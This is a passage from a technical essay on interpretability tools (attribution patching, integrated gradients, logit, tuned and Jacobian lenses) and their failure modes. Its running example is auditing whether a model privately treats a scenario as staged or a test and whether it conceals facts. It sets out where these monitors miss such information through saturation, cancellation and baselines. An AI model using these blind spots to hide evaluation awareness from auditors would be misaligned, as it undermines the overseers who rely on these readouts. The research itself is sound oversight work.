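Worst-case results may not apply to the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test, both at predicting which way to change a feature and at identifying features the output was insensitive to. Changing the baseline from all zeros to each feature's minimum generally helped, but results with both baselines were often still near chance. Plain gradients sometimes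 did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

Despite these results, a gradient still shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, and all of these methods are right for a linear model. Running the model on altered inputs also works, but it can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features and a model whose slope has a known limit, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

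Completeness also still holds. The sigmoid's 0.482 correctly measures how much the output changes when the input goes from 4 to 0. The theorem shows only that this number can't be used to infer how the output changes when the input goes from 4 to 4.1. The later uniqueness results don't conflict with the theorem either. One of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's characterizations includes both linearity and completeness, so the theorem applies to the method it singles out.

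*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument relies on several models performing about equally well, so it is less relevant to an audit of one fixed network.

### A contrasting prompt as the baseline

For language models, researchers can take the baseline from the model's own activations. They run the model on the prompt of interest and on a contrasting prompt that differs in one respect, such as a staged email and a matched genuine one. Activation patching then replaces one component's activation in the original run with its activation from the contrasting run and records the change in output. (A component may be a single neuron or an attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between positions.) Unlike an all-zero vector, the replacement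 is a value the network produces.

Patching needs a separate run for every component, and there can be billions. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇_a L

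Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the contrasting prompt, and L is a score such as the log-probability of the right answer. A realistic baseline does not address saturation, because the gradient is still taken at a single point.

Attention is especially prone to this. A head scores the query vector at one position against the key vectors at others, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If only one key changes, its weight is exactly a sigmoid of its score. A head that already attends almost entirely to one token is therefore saturated, like the sigmoid at 4, and attribution patching will underestimate the importance of that token's key.

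Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the attention weights with the contrasting query or key, then using the gradient only for the computation after the attention weights. In the sigmoid example, this corresponds to replacing the gradient's estimate of 0.071 with the actual change of 0.482. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also found important components that attribution patching missed because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 0.10. To reduce such cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting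 estimates.

In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, both repairs reduced the number of important components the method missed. The second helped less in averages over many prompts, since cancellations tend to be specific to a prompt.

For a safety claim, missing an important component is a worse error than overrating an unimportant one. Researchers usually patch the top-ranked components to confirm them, which exposes those that scored too high but leaves the low-ranked ones unchecked. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect still missing.

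### Paths, curvature and frozen parts

Integrated gradients also works in this setting. If only one component moves from a to a′, integrating the gradient along its path gives exactly the effect that patching would measure. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the question is about the effect of moving to a′, not behaviour near a. Moving many components together takes less compute but brings back the problem with min(x₁, x₂), where a component gets zero attribution even though replacing it alone would change the output.

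The estimate also depends on which end of the path is used to compute the gradient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that ordinary attribution patching takes the gradient at the original input, while a common path-based version, run with a single step, takes it at the contrasting input. For a sigmoid with an original input of 4 and a contrasting input of 0, the first method estimates a change of 0.071 and the second estimates 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. The true change is 0.482.

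Another option is to add the curvature term to the linear estimate. For the sigmoid at 4, this raises the estimated fall from 0.071 to 0.207, less than half the true value. Splitting the path into five parts and adding the curvature term in each gives 0.481.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested a single curvature correction and several corrections along the path on language models. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, attribution patching had an error of 18%. A single correction reduced this to 12%, and five corrections along the path reduced it to 3.0%. Integrated gradients with ten steps had an error of 3.3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the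 error from 22% to 47%.

The corrections helped much less with factual recall. Five corrections reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B only from 53% to 49%. Integrated gradients was too computationally demanding to run on that model, but on the smaller Gemma-2-2B it left an error of 41%. Since the full integral would be exact for a single component, either ten steps are too few for these paths or the error has some source besides curvature. The first explanation would fit the sharp boundaries that Janiak and colleagues found between real activations.

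Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the linear estimate. For the sigmoid at 4, the score is 1.9, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In a completely flat region, such as at x = 2 on the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope and the curvature are both zero. By their convention, the score still flags the component, but a single correction adds nothing to its estimate.

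They argue that most of the error comes from the network downstream, which would make repairs at the component itself incomplete. For MLP neurons, local curvature was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network, and using it as a correction was worse than no correction. But they did not test Kramár and colleagues' method, and recalculating a softmax exactly is different from estimating its curvature, so these results don't show that the attention repair fails.

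*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient altogether. It freezes nonlinear parts of the network during the backward pass, much as Golden did for the detached Jacobian. On 100 prompts for the same task of identifying who receives the object, this raised the correlation with true patching effects from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

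A more direct approach is to measure some of the errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. It also found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. Patching a small sample of components reveals the typical error, which researchers can subtract from the other estimates. On Gemma-2-9B this reduced the error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the top-ranked components. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75 to 79%.

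### Does the path or the baseline matter more?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared several of these methods on four models. Each method scores the connections between a model's components. The benchmark keeps varying numbers of the top-scoring connections, replaces the rest with values from a contrasting prompt, and measures how far the model's behaviour departs from the original, with 0 being best. It also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit, on which a perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.5.

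| Method | GPT-2, who receives the object | Qwen-2.5, same task | Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Average of 11 model–task pairs | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, average activation as baseline | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, contrasting prompt as baseline | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
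| Path between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Path between activations, layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the path between inputs performs best overall, but the baseline appears to have made a larger difference, judging by the averages in the table. Moving from an average activation to a contrasting prompt reduced the distance from 0.19 to 0.08. Adding a path between inputs reduced it only from 0.08 to 0.07, and much of that second reduction came from one model.

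However, the benchmark favours contrasting prompts because it also uses them to replace the connections left out of the circuit. On the circuit that was known independently, the average activation did slightly better than the contrasting prompt. Mueller and colleagues also note that the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. Swapping two names in a sentence tests how the model distinguishes two people, while inserting a random new name tests how it distinguishes the right person from a stranger. For a claim about staged scenarios, using a badly matched "genuine" email as the baseline could accurately measure a difference other than the one the claim is about.

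### The baseline hidden in a lens

The logit lens and the J-lens don't ask the user for a baseline, but they have one. Linearizing the later layers, f, at h₀ gives:

f(h) ≈ f(h₀) + J(h − h₀) = J h + (f(h₀) − J h₀)

The part in brackets doesn't depend on h. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep such a constant when they expand each layer, but a lens drops it and passes only J h to the normalization and unembedding. Since J h = J(h − 0), the lens describes the linear effect of changing a vector of zeros to h. The logit lens does the same with J equal to the identity matrix.

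The constant can be large. For the sigmoid linearized at 4, the slope times the input is 0.071 and the constant is 0.911, so a readout that left out the constant would account for only 7% of the output. In the one-block model from the discussion of normalization, J h₀ equaled h₀, so the constant contained everything the block added.

Zero also represents "no information" poorly. Real activations lie far from it, and normalization can't give a zero vector a direction. Activations from ordinary text share many features, and using a zero baseline means treating those shared features as content. A word can then rank highly because the activation comes from the middle of an English email, regardless of what the email says.

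The J-lens averages the Jacobian, which leaves the baseline at zero. Averaging replaces J with an average matrix and the bracketed term with an average that is the same for every activation the lens is applied to.

### Subtracting a control

The constant is the same for every activation, so it cancels when two activations are subtracted. For a staged email with activation h_s and a matched genuine email with activation h_g, the difference in linear predictions is J(h_s − h_g). The cancellation is exact only before the final normalization, which rescales the two vectors by different amounts. Subtracting the activations first and then multiplying by J and the unembedding is therefore safer than comparing two finished word lists.

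If no matched prompt exists, subtracting the average activation over a set of similar texts has a similar effect. Suppose that, before normalization, a lens gives "email" a score of 9.2 and "fake" a score of 6.0 on a staged email, and that the scores for an average email are 9.0 and 4.0. "Email" ranks first in the raw list, but after subtraction it scores 0.2 and "fake" scores 2.0. The baseline depends on which texts are averaged. With an average over all kinds of text, "email" would probably stay near the top.

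One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows the value of a control prompt. The researchers told models to concentrate on a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, and the concept appeared at the top of the J-lens. Their control prompt mentioned the concept without the instruction to concentrate on it. For two of the three kinds of task, the mention alone put the concept at the top in most trials, and the instruction added only a little. Similarly, a prompt that contains the word "test" could produce "test" in a readout even if the model has formed no view about being tested.

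Subtraction can also remove what an auditor is looking for. If a model suspects that every email in the control set is fake, "fake" will have the same high score throughout, and the difference will be zero, as it would be for a model with no suspicion. The raw scores are therefore worth reporting alongside the differences.

### When the constant does all the work

The tuned lens keeps a constant term, the trained bias b in A h + b. In early layers, it predicts the model's next token better than the logit lens does, which might suggest that it finds information the logit lens misses.

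Anthropic's researchers compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as part of their work on the J-lens. In roughly the first third of the model, the two lenses' vectors for each word pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Their readouts still disagreed strongly, but the disagreement almost vanished when the researchers removed the tuned lens's bias, b. In these layers A had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's advantage came from the bias alone. Since b is the same for every input, that advantage carries no information about the prompt.

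This may affect how to interpret the results of *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), which applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B. At the first layer, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. The paper concludes that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them later.

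But a lens trained to predict the next token from an activation with little usable information would also learn to favour common tokens, possibly through b. The guess would then come from the lens rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues support their view with ablations of the lens, and a result from Claude may not carry over to Pythia. Repeating the measurement on Pythia without b would help distinguish the two explanations.

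The same check is useful before relying on a single word from a tuned lens. Applying the final normalization and unembedding to b alone gives the words the lens favours with no input. If "fake" were among them, seeing it in the lens's output for a transcript would be weak evidence about that transcript.

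## Averaging Jacobians over many contexts

A Jacobian computed at one activation describes one context. A readout that should work on any transcript needs a single matrix, and one way to get it is to average Jacobians from many contexts. Averaging removes effects peculiar to individual contexts, but it also removes real effects that differ from one context to the next, so a word can be missing from the readout even though the activation carries the information.

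### One matrix per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged Jacobians to study how models recall facts. One of their relations, "plays the instrument", links Miles Davis to the trumpet. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", the activation s at the last token of the name already holds information about him by the middle layers. The rest of the network turns s into a final vector o, and the unembedding turns o into "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues approximated everything between s and o with one matrix and one offset per relation:

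o ≈ βWs + b

They averaged the Jacobians from eight examples to get W, and averaged o − Js over the same examples to get b. They then applied the map to new subjects and counted how often its top token matched the model's.

The factor β was 2.25 for GPT-J, the model they used most. They added it because the average Jacobian underestimated how much o changes from one subject to another, and they suspected normalization was the cause. The flat regions that Janiak and colleagues later found could also cause this underestimate.

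For 48% of the 47 relations, the map matched the model's answer for most subjects. A regression fitted to eight examples did worse, which is unsurprising because it had only eight points in a space with thousands of dimensions, while each Jacobian gives a slope in every direction. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method tested matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named 69 CEOs. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the procedure on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and found a similar spread, with 87.5% for capital cities and 7.5% for people's fathers.

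An activation may encode a fact linearly even when the score is low. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on more examples per relation to predict the answer's own token vector. Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear encoding for that target, but the probes found one for people, companies, buildings and other categories. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* calls the Jacobian approximation crude and finds, using a different test, that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the question.

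High scores can also mislead, because a match counts only the answer's first token. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo where people had studied, the answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well without distinguishing one university from another. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of other relations. They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties that recur across relations more than they encode distinct relations.

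Rohweder and colleagues also separated the map into two parts. In their version, which applies β inside the offset as well,

βWs + b = average over examples i of [ f(s_i) + βJ_i(s − s_i) ]

The average of f(s_i), called the anchor, is the same for every subject. The other part depends on the subject. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the full map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12. It still gave 12 capitals when its subject part was replaced with the one from the map for largest cities. The anchor alone gave none. So the anchor determined which attribute the map returned, and the subject part supplied information about the country.

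Relation maps can also recover facts that don't appear in a model's output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the statement a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top token was the true answer 2% of the time, while the relation map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. But someone has to choose the relation beforehand, such as a country's capital, and an auditor who doesn't know what a model might be concealing won't know which one to choose.

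### Building the Jacobian lens

The J-lens avoids that choice by averaging over text of every kind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here t is the position of the activation, and t′ is a position whose final vector the activation affects. Attention carries information forward, so t′ can come later than t. The word "fake" can therefore rank highly because the activation makes it more likely twenty tokens later, even if it would make no sense as the next word.

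The lens also omits the anchor. By analogy with the countries experiment, this removes the part that identifies the question being answered and leaves what the activation makes available for many questions. Without the anchor, β is unnecessary too, because multiplying the whole result by a constant doesn't change the ranking.

Anthropic's researchers calculated the matrices from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to a model's training data:

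1. Run the model on a sequence and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one number in the final vector, say the i-th, and add it up over all positions. A single backward pass gives the gradient of this sum with respect to every stored activation.
3. For each layer, average these gradients over positions. The result is row i of that sequence's Jacobian.
4. Repeat for every number in the final vector, which takes one backward pass each.
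5. Average the matrices over all the sequences.

The formula averages over target positions, while step 2 sums over them. If all sequences have the same length and the average weights every pair of positions equally, the readout is the same either way. For example, a 128-token sequence has 8,256 pairs with t′ ≥ t. Dividing the sum of their Jacobians by 128 instead of 8,256 makes the matrix 64.5 times larger, and the final normalization removes this factor.

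Only 128 of those pairs, or 1.6%, have t′ equal to t, so nearly all the slopes in the average describe effects on later tokens, up to 127 positions ahead. However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measured the size of each pair's Jacobian in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. These were mainly pairs where t′ is at or near t, and pairs involving a few positions with unusually wide influence.

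Anthropic's researchers tried several variants on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Choice | Default | Alternatives | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Second-to-last | Last | The last block specialises in the next token and can add noise |
| Attention patterns | Free to change | Held fixed | Separates what attention moves from where it looks |
| Target positions | Current and later | Current only, or later only | Separates effects on the next token from effects passed forward |
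| Way of combining | Mean | Median, or a mean without outliers | A few very large Jacobians can dominate a mean |
| Text | 1,000 general sequences | Fewer sequences, restricted text, some positions skipped | Tests how much the result depends on the sample |

The variants performed similarly. The mean with the second-to-last layer as target was slightly better at finding known intermediate concepts, and holding attention fixed could produce directions with larger effects on the output. Restricting the text gave no meaningful improvement. Ten sequences, which contain more than 80,000 pairs of positions, were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more text helped modestly.

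The choice of pairs may matter more than the amount of text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the 20% of pairs with the largest Jacobians. A known concept then reached the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7. With only the top 1% of pairs, the average fell to 16.5. Using only pairs with t′ = t gave 17.1, and leaving those pairs out gave 15.0, so effects on current and later tokens both contribute. The measure doesn't penalize false alarms, so a lens that showed the same concepts on unrelated prompts would score just as well.

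Rohweder and colleagues built a lens by averaging Jacobians over a much narrower set of contexts: the prompt "{} is known for", filled in with entities of one type, such as countries. Although the lens used no information about any relation, its ranking of OLMo's answers predicted which relations a linear map could fit, with a rank correlation of 0.74 over 28 relations. In GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, the plain logit lens predicted this better.

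One version of their lens subtracts an average of reference entities before it applies the Jacobians, which can remove the answer when the references share it. For a group of French speakers, the median rank of the word "French" was 47 when the eight references were people who did not speak French, and 665 when all eight did. With the same French-speaking references but no subtraction, the rank was 55.

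### A small push compared with a fitted line

Another way to get one matrix per layer is to use regression to fit the matrix that best predicts later vectors from earlier ones. The tuned lens does something similar. Regression and Jacobian averaging can produce quite different word lists.

One explanation is that regression captures which final vector usually accompanies an activation, whereas the Jacobian captures the effect of a tiny change to the activation. If an activation contains "France" and later layers use it to compute "Paris", the two occur together, so the regression matrix maps "France" to "Paris". Slightly increasing the "France" component, however, rarely switches a later computation on or off, so the Jacobian readout mostly shows what the activation contains before the later layers process it.

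A toy network shows the difference exactly. Let a be 1 when the activation contains "France" and 0 when it doesn't. The later layers copy a into the score for "France" and add 1 to the score for "Paris" when a is above 0.5.

- The slope for "France" is 1 everywhere. The slope for "Paris" is 0 at both a = 0 and a = 1, because a tiny change at either point doesn't cross the threshold. The average slopes are 1 and 0.
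- A regression line through the data has a slope of 1 for both words, because both scores rise by 1 when a goes from 0 to 1.

A lens built by regression would give the two words equal credit, while one built from Jacobians would show only "France".

This matches what Anthropic's researchers saw on prompts that need several steps. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer from early layers onward, in place of the intermediate steps that the J-lens showed. But the two lenses also have different targets, which are next-token probabilities for the tuned lens and vectors at current and later positions for the J-lens. A regression onto the J-lens's target vectors would test the explanation more cleanly.

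In the toy network, raising a from 0 to 1 causes the model to favour "Paris", but the average slope misses this completely, for the same reason that a gradient misses a saturated input. So if the J-lens shows "fake", that is better evidence about what the activation contains than about what the later layers will do with it. The Jacobian can still include later processing, however. If the later layers turned "France" into "Paris" by a plain matrix multiplication, with no threshold, the Jacobian would include that step in full.

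### When the two slopes are equal

Under one condition the two methods give the same matrix. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* derives it from Stein's lemma, a result in statistics about averages of slopes. With a single number h, whose probability density is p, and a function f, the argument has four steps:

1. The average slope is the integral of f′(h)p(h).
2. Integration by parts turns this into minus the integral of f(h)p′(h), provided that f(h)p(h) shrinks to zero at both extremes.
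3. Since p′ equals p times the slope of log p, the average slope of f is minus the average of f(h) times the slope of log p.
4. For a Gaussian (the bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the slope of log p is −(h − μ)/σ². The average slope is then the average of f(h)(h − μ), divided by σ². That is the covariance of f(h) and h divided by the variance of h, which is exactly the slope of the least-squares line.

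For vectors, the same argument gives

average J = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹ = W*

where W* is the least-squares matrix. The function can be as curved as it likes, within mild limits on its growth. Only the distribution of activations has to be Gaussian.

The function f(h) = h³ has slope 3h². If h follows a standard Gaussian, the average of h² is 1 and the average of h⁴ is 3, so the average slope is 3 × 1 = 3 and the least-squares slope is 3/1 = 3. If h is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average of h² is 1/3 and the average of h⁴ is 1/5. The average slope is then 3 × 1/3 = 1, but the least-squares slope is (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6, so the line with the average slope is too steep to be the best least-squares fit over this range.

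For other smooth distributions, the paper splits the slope of log p into the Gaussian formula plus a remainder r(h), and obtains the gap exactly:

W* − average J = average of [ (f(h) − average f) r(h)ᵀ ]

The gap is zero if the activations are Gaussian, and also if f is linear. Its size is at most the typical variation in the output multiplied by the typical size of r. (The evenly spread example needs an extra term, because its density drops abruptly at −1 and 1, where step 2 requires a smooth decline.)

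In Qwen3-8B, both this gap and the error left by the best linear map shrank as the starting layer moved closer to the target layer. The paper attributes the failure of J-lens readouts in early layers to both errors. It adds their squares to get a total, which is correct only if the activations vary equally and independently in every direction. In the example with h between −1 and 1, the best line through the origin has a mean squared error of 0.023, and the line with the average slope has 0.076. The extra 0.053 is the squared gap, 0.16, multiplied by the variance of h, 1/3. Adding 0.16 itself would triple the extra error. The trend across layers may well remain with a corrected formula, but the totals are hard to interpret.

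Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are notoriously far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured the effect of this in 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. He compared the least-squares matrix that predicts what a single layer adds to the residual stream with the average Jacobian of that addition. The two matrices had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 on real activations, compared with 0.98 on synthetic Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance.

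So Stein's lemma holds when its condition is met, but real activations violate that condition enough to matter. However, the 0.44 figure was not measured on a J-lens matrix, which spans many layers and includes the part of the stream that passes through each layer unchanged. Including that shared part would make the two matrices more similar, but the extra layers could make them less similar.

The explanation based on small pushes requires the two methods to give different answers, and the violation allows them to. If a in the toy network followed a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, instead of always being 0 or 1, some activations would lie right at the threshold, where the slope for "Paris" is very steep. The average slope and the least-squares slope would then both be 0.80, and the J-lens would also show "Paris".

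### What survives the average

If the average Jacobian isn't the best linear fit, we still need to say what it describes. Ostrow and colleagues point out that it may not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. For example, a network might multiply one direction by 1 and another by 0.1 in one context, and do the reverse in a second context. Each Jacobian scales one direction ten times as much as the other, but their average scales both by 0.55.

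They looked for this in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using 768 Jacobians from each. The Jacobians covered 96 texts, including news, poems, recipes, contracts and code in several languages. For each matrix, they calculated the 100 largest singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its main directions. In a two-dimensional plot of these singular value profiles, the average deviates from the individual matrices. Such a plot shows the mismatch but doesn't measure how much it affects a word list.

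Their theory describes which directions the average keeps. For a small push along a direction v, the length of the averaged response is a product:

‖Jv‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

- Magnitude is the average size of the response over contexts and later positions.
- Lag coherence is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions within each context. It is 1 if the push has the same effect on every later position, and low if the effect keeps changing.
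- Context coherence is the fraction of what is left that remains after averaging over contexts.

Consider a direction that raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, with the same effect at every later position. Its magnitude is 1, its lag coherence is 1 and its context coherence is 0. The average is zero, and the lens gives no sign of an effect that was large in every single context. If the split is 60 to 40, the average is 0.2. A direction with a steady effect of 0.3 would then count for more in the lens, although its effect in any one context is less than a third as large. (A median would give the 60-to-40 direction the full value of 1, which is one reason to compare it with the mean.)

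In safety work, for example, information that a scenario is staged might make a model more likely to comply with a request in harmless role-play and less likely to comply in what looks like an audit. The lens could then show no link between that information and the word "comply", even though the information drives the decision in both cases. It might still show "fake" if the effect on that word is consistent across contexts.

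The product formula holds for any set of Jacobians because each factor's denominator cancels the previous factor's numerator. The open question is whether we can predict which information will have a steady effect. Ostrow and colleagues tested this on an artificial prediction task with three hidden variables. Each variable moves around a ring of states, and the tokens reveal the states only some of the time. The researchers worked out the best possible predictor, used it to forecast the order in which the lens should pick up the variables, and compared that forecast with the order in trained two-layer transformers.

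When the variables differed in how long they persisted, which changes only the magnitude, the forecast was right in every training run. When they differed in how fast they moved around the ring, with faster movement lowering lag coherence, the forecast was right in every run at one layer and in all but one at the other. Another experiment varied context coherence by adding a key that sometimes reversed the meaning of what the token revealed. The order again matched the forecast, but with more noise, and several of the lens's main directions tracked the key or whether the states were visible.

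In that last test, the theory predicted a context coherence of zero for the least coherent variable, but the trained transformers had a much higher value. They may have learned to handle the reversal in a way that keeps later processing steady. If large models do this too, complete cancellation could be rarer than the arithmetic suggests. But all the evidence comes from toy models trained on tasks designed so that researchers could adjust each factor.

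The theory also suggests a lens for information that changes quickly from token to token, such as grammar. This lens multiplies the Jacobian for each later position by an oscillating weight before averaging, so that effects that oscillate at the same rate add up instead of cancelling. In the toy transformers, changing the rate revealed different hidden variables, as predicted.

For a particular claim, researchers can check for cancellation without building a new lens:

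1. Choose the word and a direction that should carry the information, such as the difference between activations for staged and genuine scenarios.
2. In each of many contexts, compute the gradient of the word's score with respect to the activation, and take its dot product with the direction.
3. Look at all the values as well as their average.

An average near zero can mean either that small pushes along this direction hardly affect the word in any of the contexts, or that large positive and negative effects cancel out in the lens's average. Checking the value for each context distinguishes these cases, but it can still miss an effect hidden by saturation.

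Sorting the values by type of context would show where the effect is consistent, and a lens averaged over only those contexts would preserve it. Anthropic tried restricting the text used for averaging and found no improvement. But it judged the variants by how well they recovered ordinary intermediate words, and that test could miss an effect that reverses between role-play and audits.

### How distance and loops affect the lens

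Cancellation probably grows with the number of layers between the activation and the target. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied this effect in a standard 64-layer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and in two models that reuse layers. Ouro-2.6B runs a stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has a core of four layers, which Wang and Reid ran 16 times between short opening and closing stages. They built each lens from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens.

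Wang and Reid measured the size of each average Jacobian on a scale where a matrix that leaves every vector unchanged has size 1. In Ouro, the average was 1.24 one layer before the target and between 0.13 and 0.3 more than one loop away. In Qwen, it was 0.46 when the target was 39 layers away. They attribute the decline to cancellation between prompts. This is a more likely cause than shrinking of the individual Jacobians, because *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* found that the individual Jacobians in Qwen3-8B were larger in earlier layers.

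Even so, a lens that rarely matches the model's output can recover some content. At 39 layers, Qwen's lens agreed with the model's final top token only 2% of the time, but it still recovered "Italy", which doesn't appear in the prompt, from a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". Wang and Reid conclude that a few directions with consistent effects survive while the rest cancel, as the coherence theory would predict. A poor match with the model's output is therefore a bad reason to dismiss a J-lens readout.

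In Ouro, a standard lens targeting the end of the final loop showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops, but lenses targeting the end of each loop showed "Italy" from the second loop onward. The average Jacobian across the boundary between loops didn't carry the word, although it was recoverable on both sides. The Jacobian carried the rest of the activation better, with a cosine similarity to the real later state of 0.31 to 0.45, compared with 0.19 in Qwen.

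The likely cause is Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of every loop to produce a next-token prediction. Each loop apparently converts its results into a form suited to that prediction, and the next loop converts them back through a nonlinear step that no single matrix can approximate. Wang and Reid tracked this on one riddle, so it isn't clear how general the loss is. But someone using only the standard lens would have concluded that the early loops held nothing of interest.

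Huginn's lenses work only within about two repetitions of the core before their target. On a riddle whose answer was Tokyo, the lens aimed at repetition 4 ranked the word first at repetitions 2 and 3, and the lens aimed at repetition 8 did so at repetition 7. The limit partly reflects the model itself, which feeds the encoded input back in at every repetition. When the researchers removed this input from repetition 8 onward, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition.

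Multiplying shorter lenses together doesn't always give the same result as one long lens. For a single prompt, the Jacobian across two stages is the product of the Jacobians for each stage, but the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. Suppose both stages multiply a direction by 1 in half of contexts and by −1 in the rest, and their factors always match. Each stage averages to zero, so the product of the averages is zero. But the combined factor is 1 in every context, so the true average is 1.

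In Ouro, multiplying the average Jacobians on either side of a loop boundary nearly reproduced the direct average, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 1.00. The range was 0.69 to 0.95 for Qwen and 0.25 to 0.84 for Huginn. In Qwen and Huginn, what one stage does in a given context is evidently related to what the next stage does. A chain of short lenses loses effects that reverse and then reverse back, which a lens fitted over the whole distance keeps.

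The distance between an activation and its lens's target can also distort comparisons between layers. When Wang and Reid read Huginn with lenses aimed at four widely spaced repetitions, concepts seemed to accumulate as the computation went on. This apparent build-up came from the spacing of the lenses. After they added a lens for the end of every repetition, so that each activation was about equally far from its target, the number of readable concepts stayed roughly level through most of the core.

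## Checking a readout against content known in advance

Averaging can remove a real effect from a lens, and a word can rank highly for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Researchers can check for both faults by reading activations whose content they already know. They write questions that a model can answer only by working out a particular concept as an intermediate step, then look for that concept in the readout. If "spider" doesn't appear in the readout while a model answers a question about spiders, there is little reason to rely on the same lens to detect "fake".

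### A two-step question

One prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model continues with "8". To answer, it has to identify the animal, but "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a lens can't recover this intermediate concept just by repeating the input or predicting the output.

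A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Have the model answer immediately, with no written working, and keep the prompt only if the answer is right. A model that gets it wrong may never have worked out "spider".
2. Choose one token position in advance, such as the final "is".
3. Apply the lens at that position in every layer and record the rank of "spider" in each list.
4. Keep the best rank.

Suppose "spider" ranks 9,000th, 40th, 3rd and 12th at four layers. Its best rank is 3, so the prompt counts as a success for any cutoff k of 3 or more. The score pass@k is the fraction of known concepts whose best rank is k or better.

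Because the result depends on k, Anthropic's researchers computed pass@k for a range of cutoffs and plotted it against log k. They then took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If the largest cutoff is K, a concept with best rank r contributes

1 − log r / log K

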